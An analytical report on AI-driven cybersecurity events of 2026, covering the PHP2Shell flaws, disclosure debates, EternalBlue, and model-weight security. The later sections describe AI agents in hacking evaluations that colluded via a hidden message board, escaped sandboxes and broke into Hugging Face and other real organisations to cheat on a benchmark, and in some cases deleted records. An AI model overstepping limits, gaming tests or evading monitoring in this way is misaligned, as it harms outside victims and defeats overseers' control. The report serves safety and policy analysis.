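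Lambert was arguing against people who had expected far worse. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours had said on 10 April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. Anthropic had warned that the spread of such abilities could severely affect economies, public safety and national security. Zvi Mowshowitz, who also writes a newsletter on AI, had predicted chaos because attackers would learn of unknown flaws in essentially all the world's software. Lambert considers Mowshowitz's prediction more reasonable than the other two.

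Lambert's comparison leaves out the unusually large numbers of fixes that Mozilla, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and others released in the 143 days between April and August. If GLM-5.3 did little harm in its first month, one possible reason is that the head start had worked. If Mythos Preview had been released openly in April, software would not yet have had those fixes, and maintainers would have had no warning.

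On the other hand, the repairs that outsiders can count were few. As of 8 September, eleven days after GLM-5.3's weights were due, Anthropic knew of 421 fixes in open-source projects, out of more than 26,000 suspected flaws. If attackers could have used most of the rest, a quiet September is surprising and suggests that something other than a lack of tools held them back. One explanation, which Lambert gives in his discussion of the Firefox experiment, is that an exploit is only one step in an attack. The attacker still has to bring victims to the malicious page and use the stolen files.

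A month was also a short time to judge by, because attackers need time to adopt a new tool and their victims may not notice a break-in for months. When Lambert returned to the subject on 30 October, people were already speaking of "Black October" because of a series of critical flaws and reported hacks.

He wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and that he was not a security expert. He was not sure "fine" was the right word, because he thought it suited people who, like him, already expected AI to bring difficulties, but undersold the problem to everyone else. He now expected the software industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works, and he gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability rather than a catastrophe. He still distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure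 failing, and said that only the first had happened.

He also said that open models provide balance between attackers and defenders. He was partly right, because GLM-5.3 gave unfiltered help to defenders whom Anthropic and OpenAI had not approved. But attackers got it on the same day, and many of those defenders were maintainers who already had more reports than they could handle.

Part of the dispute is about words, since Wiblin did not say how much damage would count as a disaster and Lambert did not at first say how much would still be fine. A wave of break-ins that cost companies billions but left hospitals and power stations running could fit both descriptions. For the build-first argument, it is more useful to ask how much of that damage the 143 days prevented. A developer could have good reason to hold back a model even if releasing it would have been expensive rather than catastrophic.

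## The PHP flaws of October 2026

The two most alarming flaws of Black October were in PHP, a programming language that runs on most of the world's web servers. Defenders using frontier models found them first and had more than two months to prepare a fix. Even so, someone tried to exploit the flaws four days before the fix came out.

### What PHP does

When a customer opens a page on a shop's website, a program on the shop's server usually puts the page together, for instance by looking up prices and stock. Programmers often write such programs in PHP, a free and open-source language. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that 69.7% of websites whose server-side language is known use PHP. Many website owners have never written any PHP themselves, because they use ready-made systems written in it, such as WordPress, Drupal or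 MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia.

The two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, were in PHP itself, so a website could be vulnerable even if its own code had no mistakes, and updating WordPress did not help. In the worst case, a stranger could take over the server without a password and steal or change its data. PHP also runs inside devices that few people think of as web servers, such as firewalls and home storage drives.

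The PHP Foundation, which oversees the language, has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026).

### Discovery and repair

@IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026) reports that a PHP developer had already noticed signs of the underlying problem in 2024 while dealing with the results of a security audit. Nobody knew how to exploit it, so the developers dealt with clearer problems first. Each proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking existing programs, and the work stalled because the developers could not agree on one. The foundation later called this a structural failure.

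OpenAI launched its Patch the Planet initiative on 22 June 2026 with the security company Trail of Bits. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the initiative aimed to combine the company's best hacking models with human experts who would review the findings and help write patches. In the first week, the engineers proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 reports across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026).

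Calif, a Californian security company in the programme, began auditing PHP with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 30 July, at the foundation's request. On 11 August, it reported that an attacker could use the problem from 2024 to take over a server. OpenAI independently identified the same cause that day.

Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found a flaw in PHP by accident. According to UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*, which relays an article in TIME, a Wiz researcher asked an AI agent whether a weakness in WordPress could also be used against Drupal. Eight hours later, the agent reported that it could not, but that it had found a problem in PHP. The researcher first assumed the agent was mistaken, but Wiz confirmed the problem and reported it on 24 August.

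One of Wiz's founders said people would probably never have found the flaw, according to Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites*. But a person had noticed the underlying problem in 2024, so AI's main contribution was showing how to exploit it. People also guided some of the AI's work. The security consultant Daniel Card says in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* that a person at Calif decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004.

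The repair took 71 days from Calif's report because it required major changes to the core of PHP. About 15 people worked on it, speaking almost daily for several weeks. AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, helped to check reports and reproduce attacks, while people decided what to change. Since July, PHP's security team had also published 15 CVEs and handled over 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

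The PHP team had more help fixing its flaw than most maintainers who received reports from Project Glasswing, and any project would have made such a flaw a top priority.

### The leak

The PHP developers planned to release the patch on 22 October. They gave it early to companies that distribute PHP so that those companies could prepare their own versions. On 20 October, the flaws' CVE numbers appeared on the forum Hacker News and on social media. One of the people who posted them, a self-employed consultant, later apologised and explained that a contact had said there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*.

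Most of the times below are from Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, which draws on the PHP Foundation's account. The decoys mentioned are servers that Amazon runs to attract and study attackers.

| Date in October 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | An Amazon decoy records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The CVE numbers begin to spread, without technical details |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP's developers announce the patch and bring it forward by a day |
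| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly posts a video of its exploit working, then deletes it |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon's decoys begin to record more attempts, probably from several attackers |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The security company Chainguard publishes software containing the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP's developers release the patch |
| 23 October | A hacking campaign against firewalls begins |
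| 26 October | CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, lists both flaws as exploited |

The PHP Foundation criticised Chainguard because attackers could study the fix for more than six hours before most users could install it, according to Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026). Chainguard's chief executive replied that he had consulted other researchers and released the fix to everyone, not only his customers. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* blames a wider rush among people with inside knowledge to break the news first, which left everyone else exposed for longer.

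The National Security Agency (NSA) urged website owners to install the patch immediately or take their sites offline until they could. Britain took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. The Netherlands closed DigiD, which people use to log in to government services, and there were similar shutdowns in Norway, Finland and Japan. Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its advice on the flaws.

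The web-traffic company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the official announcement. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote on X that there were tens of thousands of attempts in the 45 minutes after the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and eventually millions.

### Millions of attempts, few known break-ins

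These counts are weak evidence of how many attacks succeeded. Fastly, which also filters web traffic, stored about 250,000 requests from tools named after the flaws, and senders labelled about a third of them as defensive. An attacker could use the same label, but many organisations were checking whether they or others were vulnerable.

Two early reports of break-ins were unreliable. The security company Sophos reported a break-in on a customer's system but withdrew the claim on 22 October because it had found only scanning and failed attempts, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*. Three days later, Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, withdrew its claim that attackers had used the flaws against a European government. It had found a real break-in but could not confirm how the attackers got in.

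The first confirmed successful attack described in @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026) was on 24 October, against a researcher's decoy whose setup made the attack easier.

Two days later, the security company Dream reported a much more serious case. Attackers had scanned about 19,000 firewalls, chosen 240 as targets and taken over 24 of them in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. They also took over an internal server that managed firewalls, which is why some reports give a total of 25. Two of the firewalls and the server belonged to an organisation linked to the American government. Unit 42 checked and confirmed the attackers' tools and results.

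Dream suspects a Chinese connection but has not identified the attackers. According to Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network*, Dream found Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code on the attackers' systems, along with hacking tools set up to use the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, but it has no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit.

The campaign also depended on weaknesses that the firewalls' owners could have fixed. The attackers reached the firewalls through settings pages that should not have been open to the internet. To gain full control, they used a second flaw, in Linux, that had been public since May.

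Most other attackers seem to have failed because the exploit has to be adapted to each type of target. Wiz had not seen a complete, successful attack in its own data. Hacktron, a security company, tested whether AI models could adapt the exploit. Frontier models did it within hours, but the open models it tried failed. This suggests that defenders with the best models still had an advantage in October, two months after GLM-5.3's weights became public. If open models are four to seven months behind, as the estimates for GLM-5.3 suggest, attackers could have open models that can adapt such exploits by the spring of 2027.

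Many servers may still be vulnerable after a patch is released. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) cites data from the internet-scanning company Censys showing that 32.5 million PHP services still displayed a vulnerable version number a week after the patch. Only about a quarter of the services with a visible version number had a fixed version. By early November, the number of vulnerable services had fallen to about 29 million.

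Wiz's figures are more encouraging. They show the number of vulnerable machines exposed to the internet falling by about 67% in the first week, though nearly half of the affected organisations were still vulnerable. Wiz presumably sees mostly businesses that pay for security, while Censys scans the whole internet. Censys also overstates the problem somewhat, because some distributors fix old versions without changing the version number. But more than half of all PHP services hide their version, so Censys may also miss some vulnerable machines.

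Most of the remaining servers will be hard to fix. About 24 million of the 43 million services that reveal their version run PHP 8.1 or older, according to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell*. PHP's developers published repaired source code for some of these versions, but no finished release. Volunteers, including the Czech programmer Ondřej Surý, turned repairs into installable packages. In the simple model's terms, defenders had found and fixed the flaws, but d, the share of systems with the fix installed, was still low.

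The assessments published in November found little damage. The security company Kaspersky reported on 3 November that it knew of no mass break-in. About three weeks after the patch, Card told ITPro that he had seen only a few confirmed break-ins, mainly on Palo Alto firewalls, though more might be found. Some experts had come to think the threat was exaggerated.

### Did the discovery prevent an attack or cause an emergency?

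OpenAI presents the case as a success for defenders. It is an example of what OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describes in *The Defender's Window* as a chance to strengthen defences before typical attackers gain the abilities of the best AI models.

The main evidence for this reading is that Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all found ways to exploit the flaws within two weeks of each other, although some version of the flaws had existed for more than a decade. Calif and OpenAI worked in the same programme with the same company's models, so their discoveries are not very independent. Wiz's discovery is better evidence because Wiz started from a different problem, although it too used GPT-5.6 Sol, along with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If defenders could find the flaws by accident, a hostile user of a similar model could probably have done so too.

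An attacker who found the flaws first could have chosen targets while no patch existed and nobody was looking for the attack. Because defenders found them first, Cloudflare could start blocking attacks about nine hours before the official announcement, and website owners had a patch when the details became public. Fewer than 30 devices are known to have been broken into, which is a good outcome for flaws in software this common.

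The other reading is that the discovery created the emergency. No exploit was known until August. A Wiz researcher said that the flaw had gone unaddressed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) raises the possibility that without AI the flaws would never have been exploitable, and so would have been effectively harmless. Defenders showed that an exploit was possible, people with inside knowledge leaked information about it, and governments had to close public services. All the confirmed break-ins happened after the patch came out.

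This is a fair criticism of how people handled the disclosure, but a weaker one of the search for flaws. Leaving the flaws alone would have been safer only if attackers were not going to find and exploit them, and attackers were already using AI. Hacktron's result suggests that attackers with open models were not close to finding them in October, but those models were improving, and some attackers may also have been able to misuse closed models.

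Evidence that an attacker had found the flaws independently would strongly support the first reading. The only known candidate for such evidence is the attempt on 17 October. Amazon believes an attacker made it, because it came through a commercial service that hides users' addresses. Amazon does not know how this person learned of the flaws, or whether the attempt would have worked on a real website.

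Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos* points out that the known leaks all came after the attempt, so none of them explains it, and that there is no proof that AI does. The two main remaining possibilities are that the attacker found the flaws independently, in which case defenders were only just in time, or that someone told the attacker about them, in which case the defenders' discovery gave the attacker the means to attack.

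The timing slightly favours a leak. If an independent attacker was equally likely to make a first attempt on any of the 71 days between Calif's report and the patch, the chance of it falling in the last four days would be about 6%. A leak would become more likely as the release approached, because more people would know about the flaws. However, Amazon's decoys may have missed earlier attempts.

Amazon could help settle the question by comparing the attacker's code with the exploits that Calif and Wiz wrote, since a close match would point to a leak. Companies could also search their records for attempts before 11 August. Until then, no outsider could have learned of the attack from Calif's report. Amazon found the October attempt only by searching old records, according to Mynet's *Dünyayı alarma geçirmişti! 'PHP' krizinde çarpıcı detay*, which relays an article in WIRED. Amazon advised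 others to look for break-ins going back at least to 17 October, but a search that stops there can't show whether someone had the exploit in July.

### The other incidents of Black October

People used the name "Black October" for many incidents, and the evidence that AI played a part in each varies widely. The table draws on Hindustan Times, a newsletter from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, and an article by Vaishnavi Sundararajan, who works on cybersecurity at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi.

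| Incident | Evidence that AI played a part |
|---|---|
| Discovery of the PHP flaws | The finders name the models they used |
| Break-ins at more than 100 companies | Reuters reported that a criminal's AI agents worked autonomously |
| Attacks on hundreds of organisations | Microsoft said that a hacker automated them with an AI tool called ARTEX |
| Attack on 16 South Korean banks and investment companies | Hindustan Times reports that the hackers used AI agents |
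| Microsoft's largest-ever update, with over 1,400 fixes | Claude apparently helped to find many of the flaws |
| Attack on refrigerators in French supermarkets | Speculation only |
| Weak security keys at eMudhra, which issues website certificates | None in Sundararajan's account |
| A critical flaw in GitLab, where programmers store code | None in Sundararajan's account |

Sundararajan writes that AI played a role in the incidents of that week, but her evidence concerns only PHP. Researchers at the security company Claroty spent 28 minutes and about $6 using AI to build working exploits for the refrigerator systems attacked that week. This makes it plausible that the attackers used AI, but it doesn't show that they did.

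Some of the harm came from flaws that were already known. Plex, which makes software for streaming films from a home computer, had fixed four flaws in early August. Attackers began using them on 17 October, about a day after someone published an account of the flaws, and installed programs that used victims' computers to earn cryptocurrency. Owners had had more than two months to update, so automatic updates would have helped them much more than a new frontier model.

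### "Patch all the bugs"

The same week, senior people in the industry warned that patching would not be enough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he no longer thought people could "just patch all the bugs" and that they would have to "completely switch the defense model". He suggested AI might find kinds of flaws that people do not expect hackers to find, including some in hardware.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, predicted a "tsunami of vulnerabilities" and said there would not be enough time to patch critical infrastructure, according to UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* (2026). He urged security managers to ask their boards for help immediately and wrote that they needed to hold on for about 18 months.

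Altman and Clinton seem to expect different futures. Altman's remark about unexpected kinds of flaw resembles Alex Stamos's pessimistic scenario, in which each new model reveals more to fix. Clinton's figure of 18 months fits the optimistic scenario better, because it implies that defenders will eventually catch up. Jake Williams of the security company Hunter Strategy also expected more old bugs to surface, but said that "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit".

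Both men work for companies that sell AI for security. Sundararajan compares such companies to a fire service in ancient Rome that could profit from the fires it was called to put out. She also criticises OpenAI for publicising the PHP flaws before most people could fix them. Her comparison doesn't fit Clinton's appeal well, because he told managers to ask for help "not for ai, for the basics". Basic security measures would have protected many victims that month, including the owners of firewalls with exposed settings pages.

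The PHP repair gives some support to the warning about time. OpenAI said it had already found several other significant flaws and expected such discoveries to increase sharply, according to Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026). If each flaw takes 15 specialists two months to fix, the supply of specialists will soon limit how many can be fixed.

OpenAI proposed a five-stage process for such cases. Maintainers and researchers would first confirm the flaw and test a fix, then give early notice to organisations that can protect many users. They would notify governments next, then more distributors and website operators, and the group would keep helping after the patch came out. This would give defenders more time to prepare, but every stage before the patch adds people who could leak the flaw. OpenAI recognises this risk and would release the patch sooner if the flaw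 leaked, much as PHP's developers did.

A better disclosure process makes little difference to old servers that nobody maintains. OpenAI asked whether governments or operators should be able to use a flaw to get into and patch systems that they own or have permission to manage but can no longer log in to. According to Mynavi News' *PHP2Shellの緊急修正だけでは不十分、稼働環境の検証と侵害調査が必要* (2026), the NSA recommended replacing versions of PHP that no longer receive support, or switching the systems off until they have adequate protection.

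## Theft and accidents at the organisation that holds the capability

The National Security Agency kept a serious flaw in Windows secret for years and then lost control of it. A developer that builds a hazardous capability first has to do better, preventing theft and accidents until defenders are ready.

### EternalBlue

The flaw was in the part of Windows that shares files and printers across a network. Anyone who could reach an unprotected computer over the network could take it over without a password and without the user clicking on anything. The NSA wrote an exploit for it called EternalBlue. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years and gathered a great deal of intelligence with it. Officials had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough that they should tell Microsoft.

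In August 2016, an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish NSA hacking tools. Nobody has publicly established how the group got them. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft after learning of the theft.

| Date | Event | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| By about 2012 | The NSA is using EternalBlue | – |
| August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers begin to publish NSA tools | – |
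| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases a patch | 0 |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May 2017 | The WannaCry attack begins | 59 |
| 27 June 2017 | The NotPetya attack begins | 105 |

WannaCry locked people's files, demanded payment and used EternalBlue to spread between computers. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. England's health service had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the British government later put the cost to the service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage range from about $4 billion to $8 billion. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea.

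NotPetya, which both governments blamed on Russia's military, began in Ukraine and spread to companies around the world. The shipping company Maersk alone lost up to $300 million, and the White House put the total at more than $10 billion. EternalBlue was only one of the ways NotPetya spread, so it can't account for all of that damage.

The NSA wrote neither program, but its secret store supplied a part that would have been hard for the attackers to make. Another group may have copied NSA tools without stealing them. In 2019, the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group linked to China had used versions of some NSA tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published their copies. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt the tools after observing an NSA attack.

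Microsoft had released the patch for Windows 7 in March, more than eight weeks before WannaCry began. According to the security company Kaspersky, about 98% of the infected computers ran Windows 7. The weak point was again d, the share of systems with the fix installed. NotPetya also collected passwords on unpatched computers and used them to enter patched ones, so a company that had updated nearly all its machines could still lose most of them.

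### How the American government decides what to disclose

The government makes such decisions through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, or VEP. The process existed while the NSA was using EternalBlue, but the White House first published its full rules in November 2017, after the two attacks.

An agency that finds or buys knowledge of an unpublished flaw submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. Other agencies have five working days to object. If they cannot agree, a board with members from ten departments and agencies, including the Treasury, the Department of Commerce and the CIA, can decide by majority vote. The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much intelligence it could provide, and how disclosure would affect companies and allies. Every year, the board reconsiders the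 flaws it has kept secret. Agreements with foreign partners or with the seller of a flaw can limit disclosure.

Defenders of keeping some flaws secret argue that an agency that disclosed everything would lose intelligence about terrorists and hostile states, while rival agencies kept theirs secret. They can also cite the RAND study of secret exploits, in which outsiders discovered only 5.7% of the flaws within a year, because disclosing a flaw protects few people if nobody else is likely to find it.

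The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its review. That percentage is a poor measure of the risk, because one flaw like EternalBlue can matter more than a hundred minor ones.

The argument from rediscovery also leaves out theft. If an agency holds 50 flaws and outsiders find 5.7% of them each year, that is about three a year, but a thief who copies the collection gets all 50 at once. The case for keeping flaws secret therefore depends heavily on the agency's security, and the NSA was probably better protected than almost any private company.

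### Why a withheld model is a richer target

EternalBlue became much less useful to attackers as people installed the patch. No patch can do the same to a stolen model, because whoever has it can use it to look for other flaws.

Anthropic also holds records of thousands of unfixed flaws, a store closer to the NSA's. Many of the flaws are minor, but a thief who copied the records could use the serious ones without the model. Unlike the NSA, Anthropic wants maintainers to fix the flaws, so the records should lose their value as repairs are made.

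RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) identifies 38 ways to attack a developer, from bribing an employee to breaking into its suppliers. It also defines five security levels, each based on the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and most insiders |
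| 4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

The researchers thought that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably take about five more years and help from national security agencies. They advised developers to keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them and limit the ways that data can leave. The last measure works because the files are large. If a model takes up two terabytes and the systems holding it release no more than a gigabyte an hour, copying it would take at least 83 days.

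On 4 December 2026, Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. The Financial Times relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the claim. HuffPost Greece's *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* explains that the rating implies the companies can cope with conventional attacks but are still at risk from advanced state espionage.

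The companies' own claims broadly match that rating. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections in May 2025, it aimed them mainly at non-state attackers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) acknowledged that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that the company's exposure had been growing faster than its defences. In early April, Anthropic had put security ahead of other work, including some research, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that held weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

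This was a serious effort, but it came late. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since 24 February, so the company was still strengthening its defences during the months when the model was most valuable to a thief.

Nobody has publicly reported the theft of a Mythos-class model's weights from Anthropic or OpenAI, although a skilled thief would try to leave no evidence. Bloomberg has reported unauthorised use of Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web, a small group that collects information about unreleased models gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model and used it regularly afterwards. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) relayed Bloomberg's claims that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks and still had access two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through an outside supplier and had no evidence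 of any effect on its own systems.

The group used a copy that Anthropic controlled, so the company could still cut off the group's access. That makes the incident much less serious than a theft of weights. But restricted access had failed on its first day, and the people who got in were apparently hobbyists. They showed their access to a journalist, which a more hostile group might not have done.

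Every partner and tester gives attackers another possible way in. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own, one of which involved a stolen key for using public models. It believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive. *What You Can Learn From Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026) recounts how Anthropic leaked internal files and source code in late March with no attacker involved.

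These risks matter more because repairs have been slow. If maintainers fix only a tenth of the flaws in time, as Project Glasswing's figures suggest, the benefit in the simple model falls from 21 points to 4.2. A leak would still do 150 points of harm, so even if building first did not speed up rivals, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of a leak was below 2.8%. The harm figures are invented and the repair rate covers only open-source projects, but there is clearly much less room for poor security than in the original example.

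However, the developer has to protect its capability for less time. Anthropic had to protect Mythos Preview for about six months, compared with more than five years for the NSA's EternalBlue, before GLM-5.3's weights gave everyone a roughly comparable model. After that, a stolen copy would have added much less to what attackers could do, although by then Anthropic had newer models worth stealing.

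### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

A dangerous capability can also do harm while its developer still holds it. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models, mainly an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave many copies of the model, called agents, problems from ExploitGym, which tests exploit-writing on 898 flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

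Instead, they exchanged messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own programs on dozens of the company's servers, gained full control of one, and obtained limited private data and login details for its internal messaging system. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private test data into a public collection. Other agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data and products were unaffected.

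*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a review by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July, and METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

The agents were mostly trying to cheat. Of the problems they discussed on the board, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Most agents had already found a way to get the answer, but thought the scoring program would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part.

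OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 5 July, the security team began investigating an outage that agents had caused, but its leaders did not know about the message board and allowed hacking tests to resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings.

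OpenAI also had software that could read the agents' reasoning and alert staff to misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. In a later trial, OpenAI found that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The normal instructions and software around ChatGPT could also reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

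OpenAI had left off some of its usual protections to learn what the models could do without them. The build-first argument depends on this kind of measurement, since a developer cannot warn defenders about an ability it has not measured. But measuring this way means that the most capable models run with the fewest protections when their developer knows least about them. The simple model omits the harm this can cause, in this case to a company that had no part in the test.

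Hugging Face, the victim of a frontier model, could not make full use of comparable models to investigate and defend itself. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that safeguards on advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, mistook the company's investigation for an attack, so it used open-weight models instead.

### The break-ins that Anthropic found

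OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests built by an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

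Claude Opus 4.7 took login details from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It continued after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was publicly available for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran the package. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's login details to get further into its systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

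Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it had reached by the time of its report had not noticed the break-ins, and might never have learned of them without Anthropic's search.

The July account was incomplete. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Anthropic's first search had missed the relevant records, and it found them only while gathering material for METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. It also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July account had not mentioned.

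Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training, because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. By September, it thought Claude had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued its task recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed behaviour this serious.

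Britain's AI Security Institute reported another incident on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access. The problem was therefore wider than one partner's configuration mistake.

### The training pauses

Both companies interrupted work on new models. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day its review first found signs that Claude had reached the internet. For several weeks it also paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic was the second of the leading AI companies to reveal such a pause.

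OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was slowing down its AI training (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and moved staff to safety and security. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

These measures did not prevent another escape. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, this time for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had agents try to escape from its restricted systems. They found previously unknown weaknesses and ways to reach the internet, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October.

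In a separate review, METR and Redwood found further weaknesses, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but that the reviewers had not verified the fixes. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

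The pauses are good evidence that both companies would accept some delay for safety, although both paused only after their models had harmed outsiders. They also show a tension between containment and lead. OpenAI's two pauses came to 25 days, and a rival that ignored similar accidents would have kept training. (The incidents also led to calls for the whole industry to slow down.)

### Is it better that a careful developer fails first?

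A supporter of building first can reply that such failures were coming anyway, and that it is better if they are discovered by a developer that investigates them, tells the victims and publishes what it learned. The first claim has some support, since METR had documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

The second part depends on what the developers disclosed, and when.

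| Incident | When it began | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview | 7 April | Bloomberg, 21 April |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July |
| Three break-ins by Claude models | April for the earliest | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in British tests | – | AI Security Institute, 4 August |
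| Fourth break-in by a Claude model | January | Anthropic, September |

Anthropic's disclosures in July and September are the best evidence for the reply. The company looked for incidents that the victims had not reported and published embarrassing details about its own models. OpenAI's announcement may have prompted that search, which also supports the reply, because one company's openness led another to find problems. Both companies then published changes that other developers can copy, such as checking that a test is sealed before it begins and monitoring it as it runs.

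The Hugging Face case is weaker evidence because the victim detected the attack and announced it five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned its agents were to blame when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details and found that the company had already done so. OpenAI disclosed its role quickly, a day after making the connection. But Hugging Face was already investigating, so nobody can tell whether OpenAI would have been as open about an attack that no one else had noticed.

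OpenAI also limited what outsiders could check. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and June. Three researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposts METR's text. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they identified. Their review is therefore useful evidence of how the agents behaved, but much weaker evidence of why OpenAI failed to stop them.

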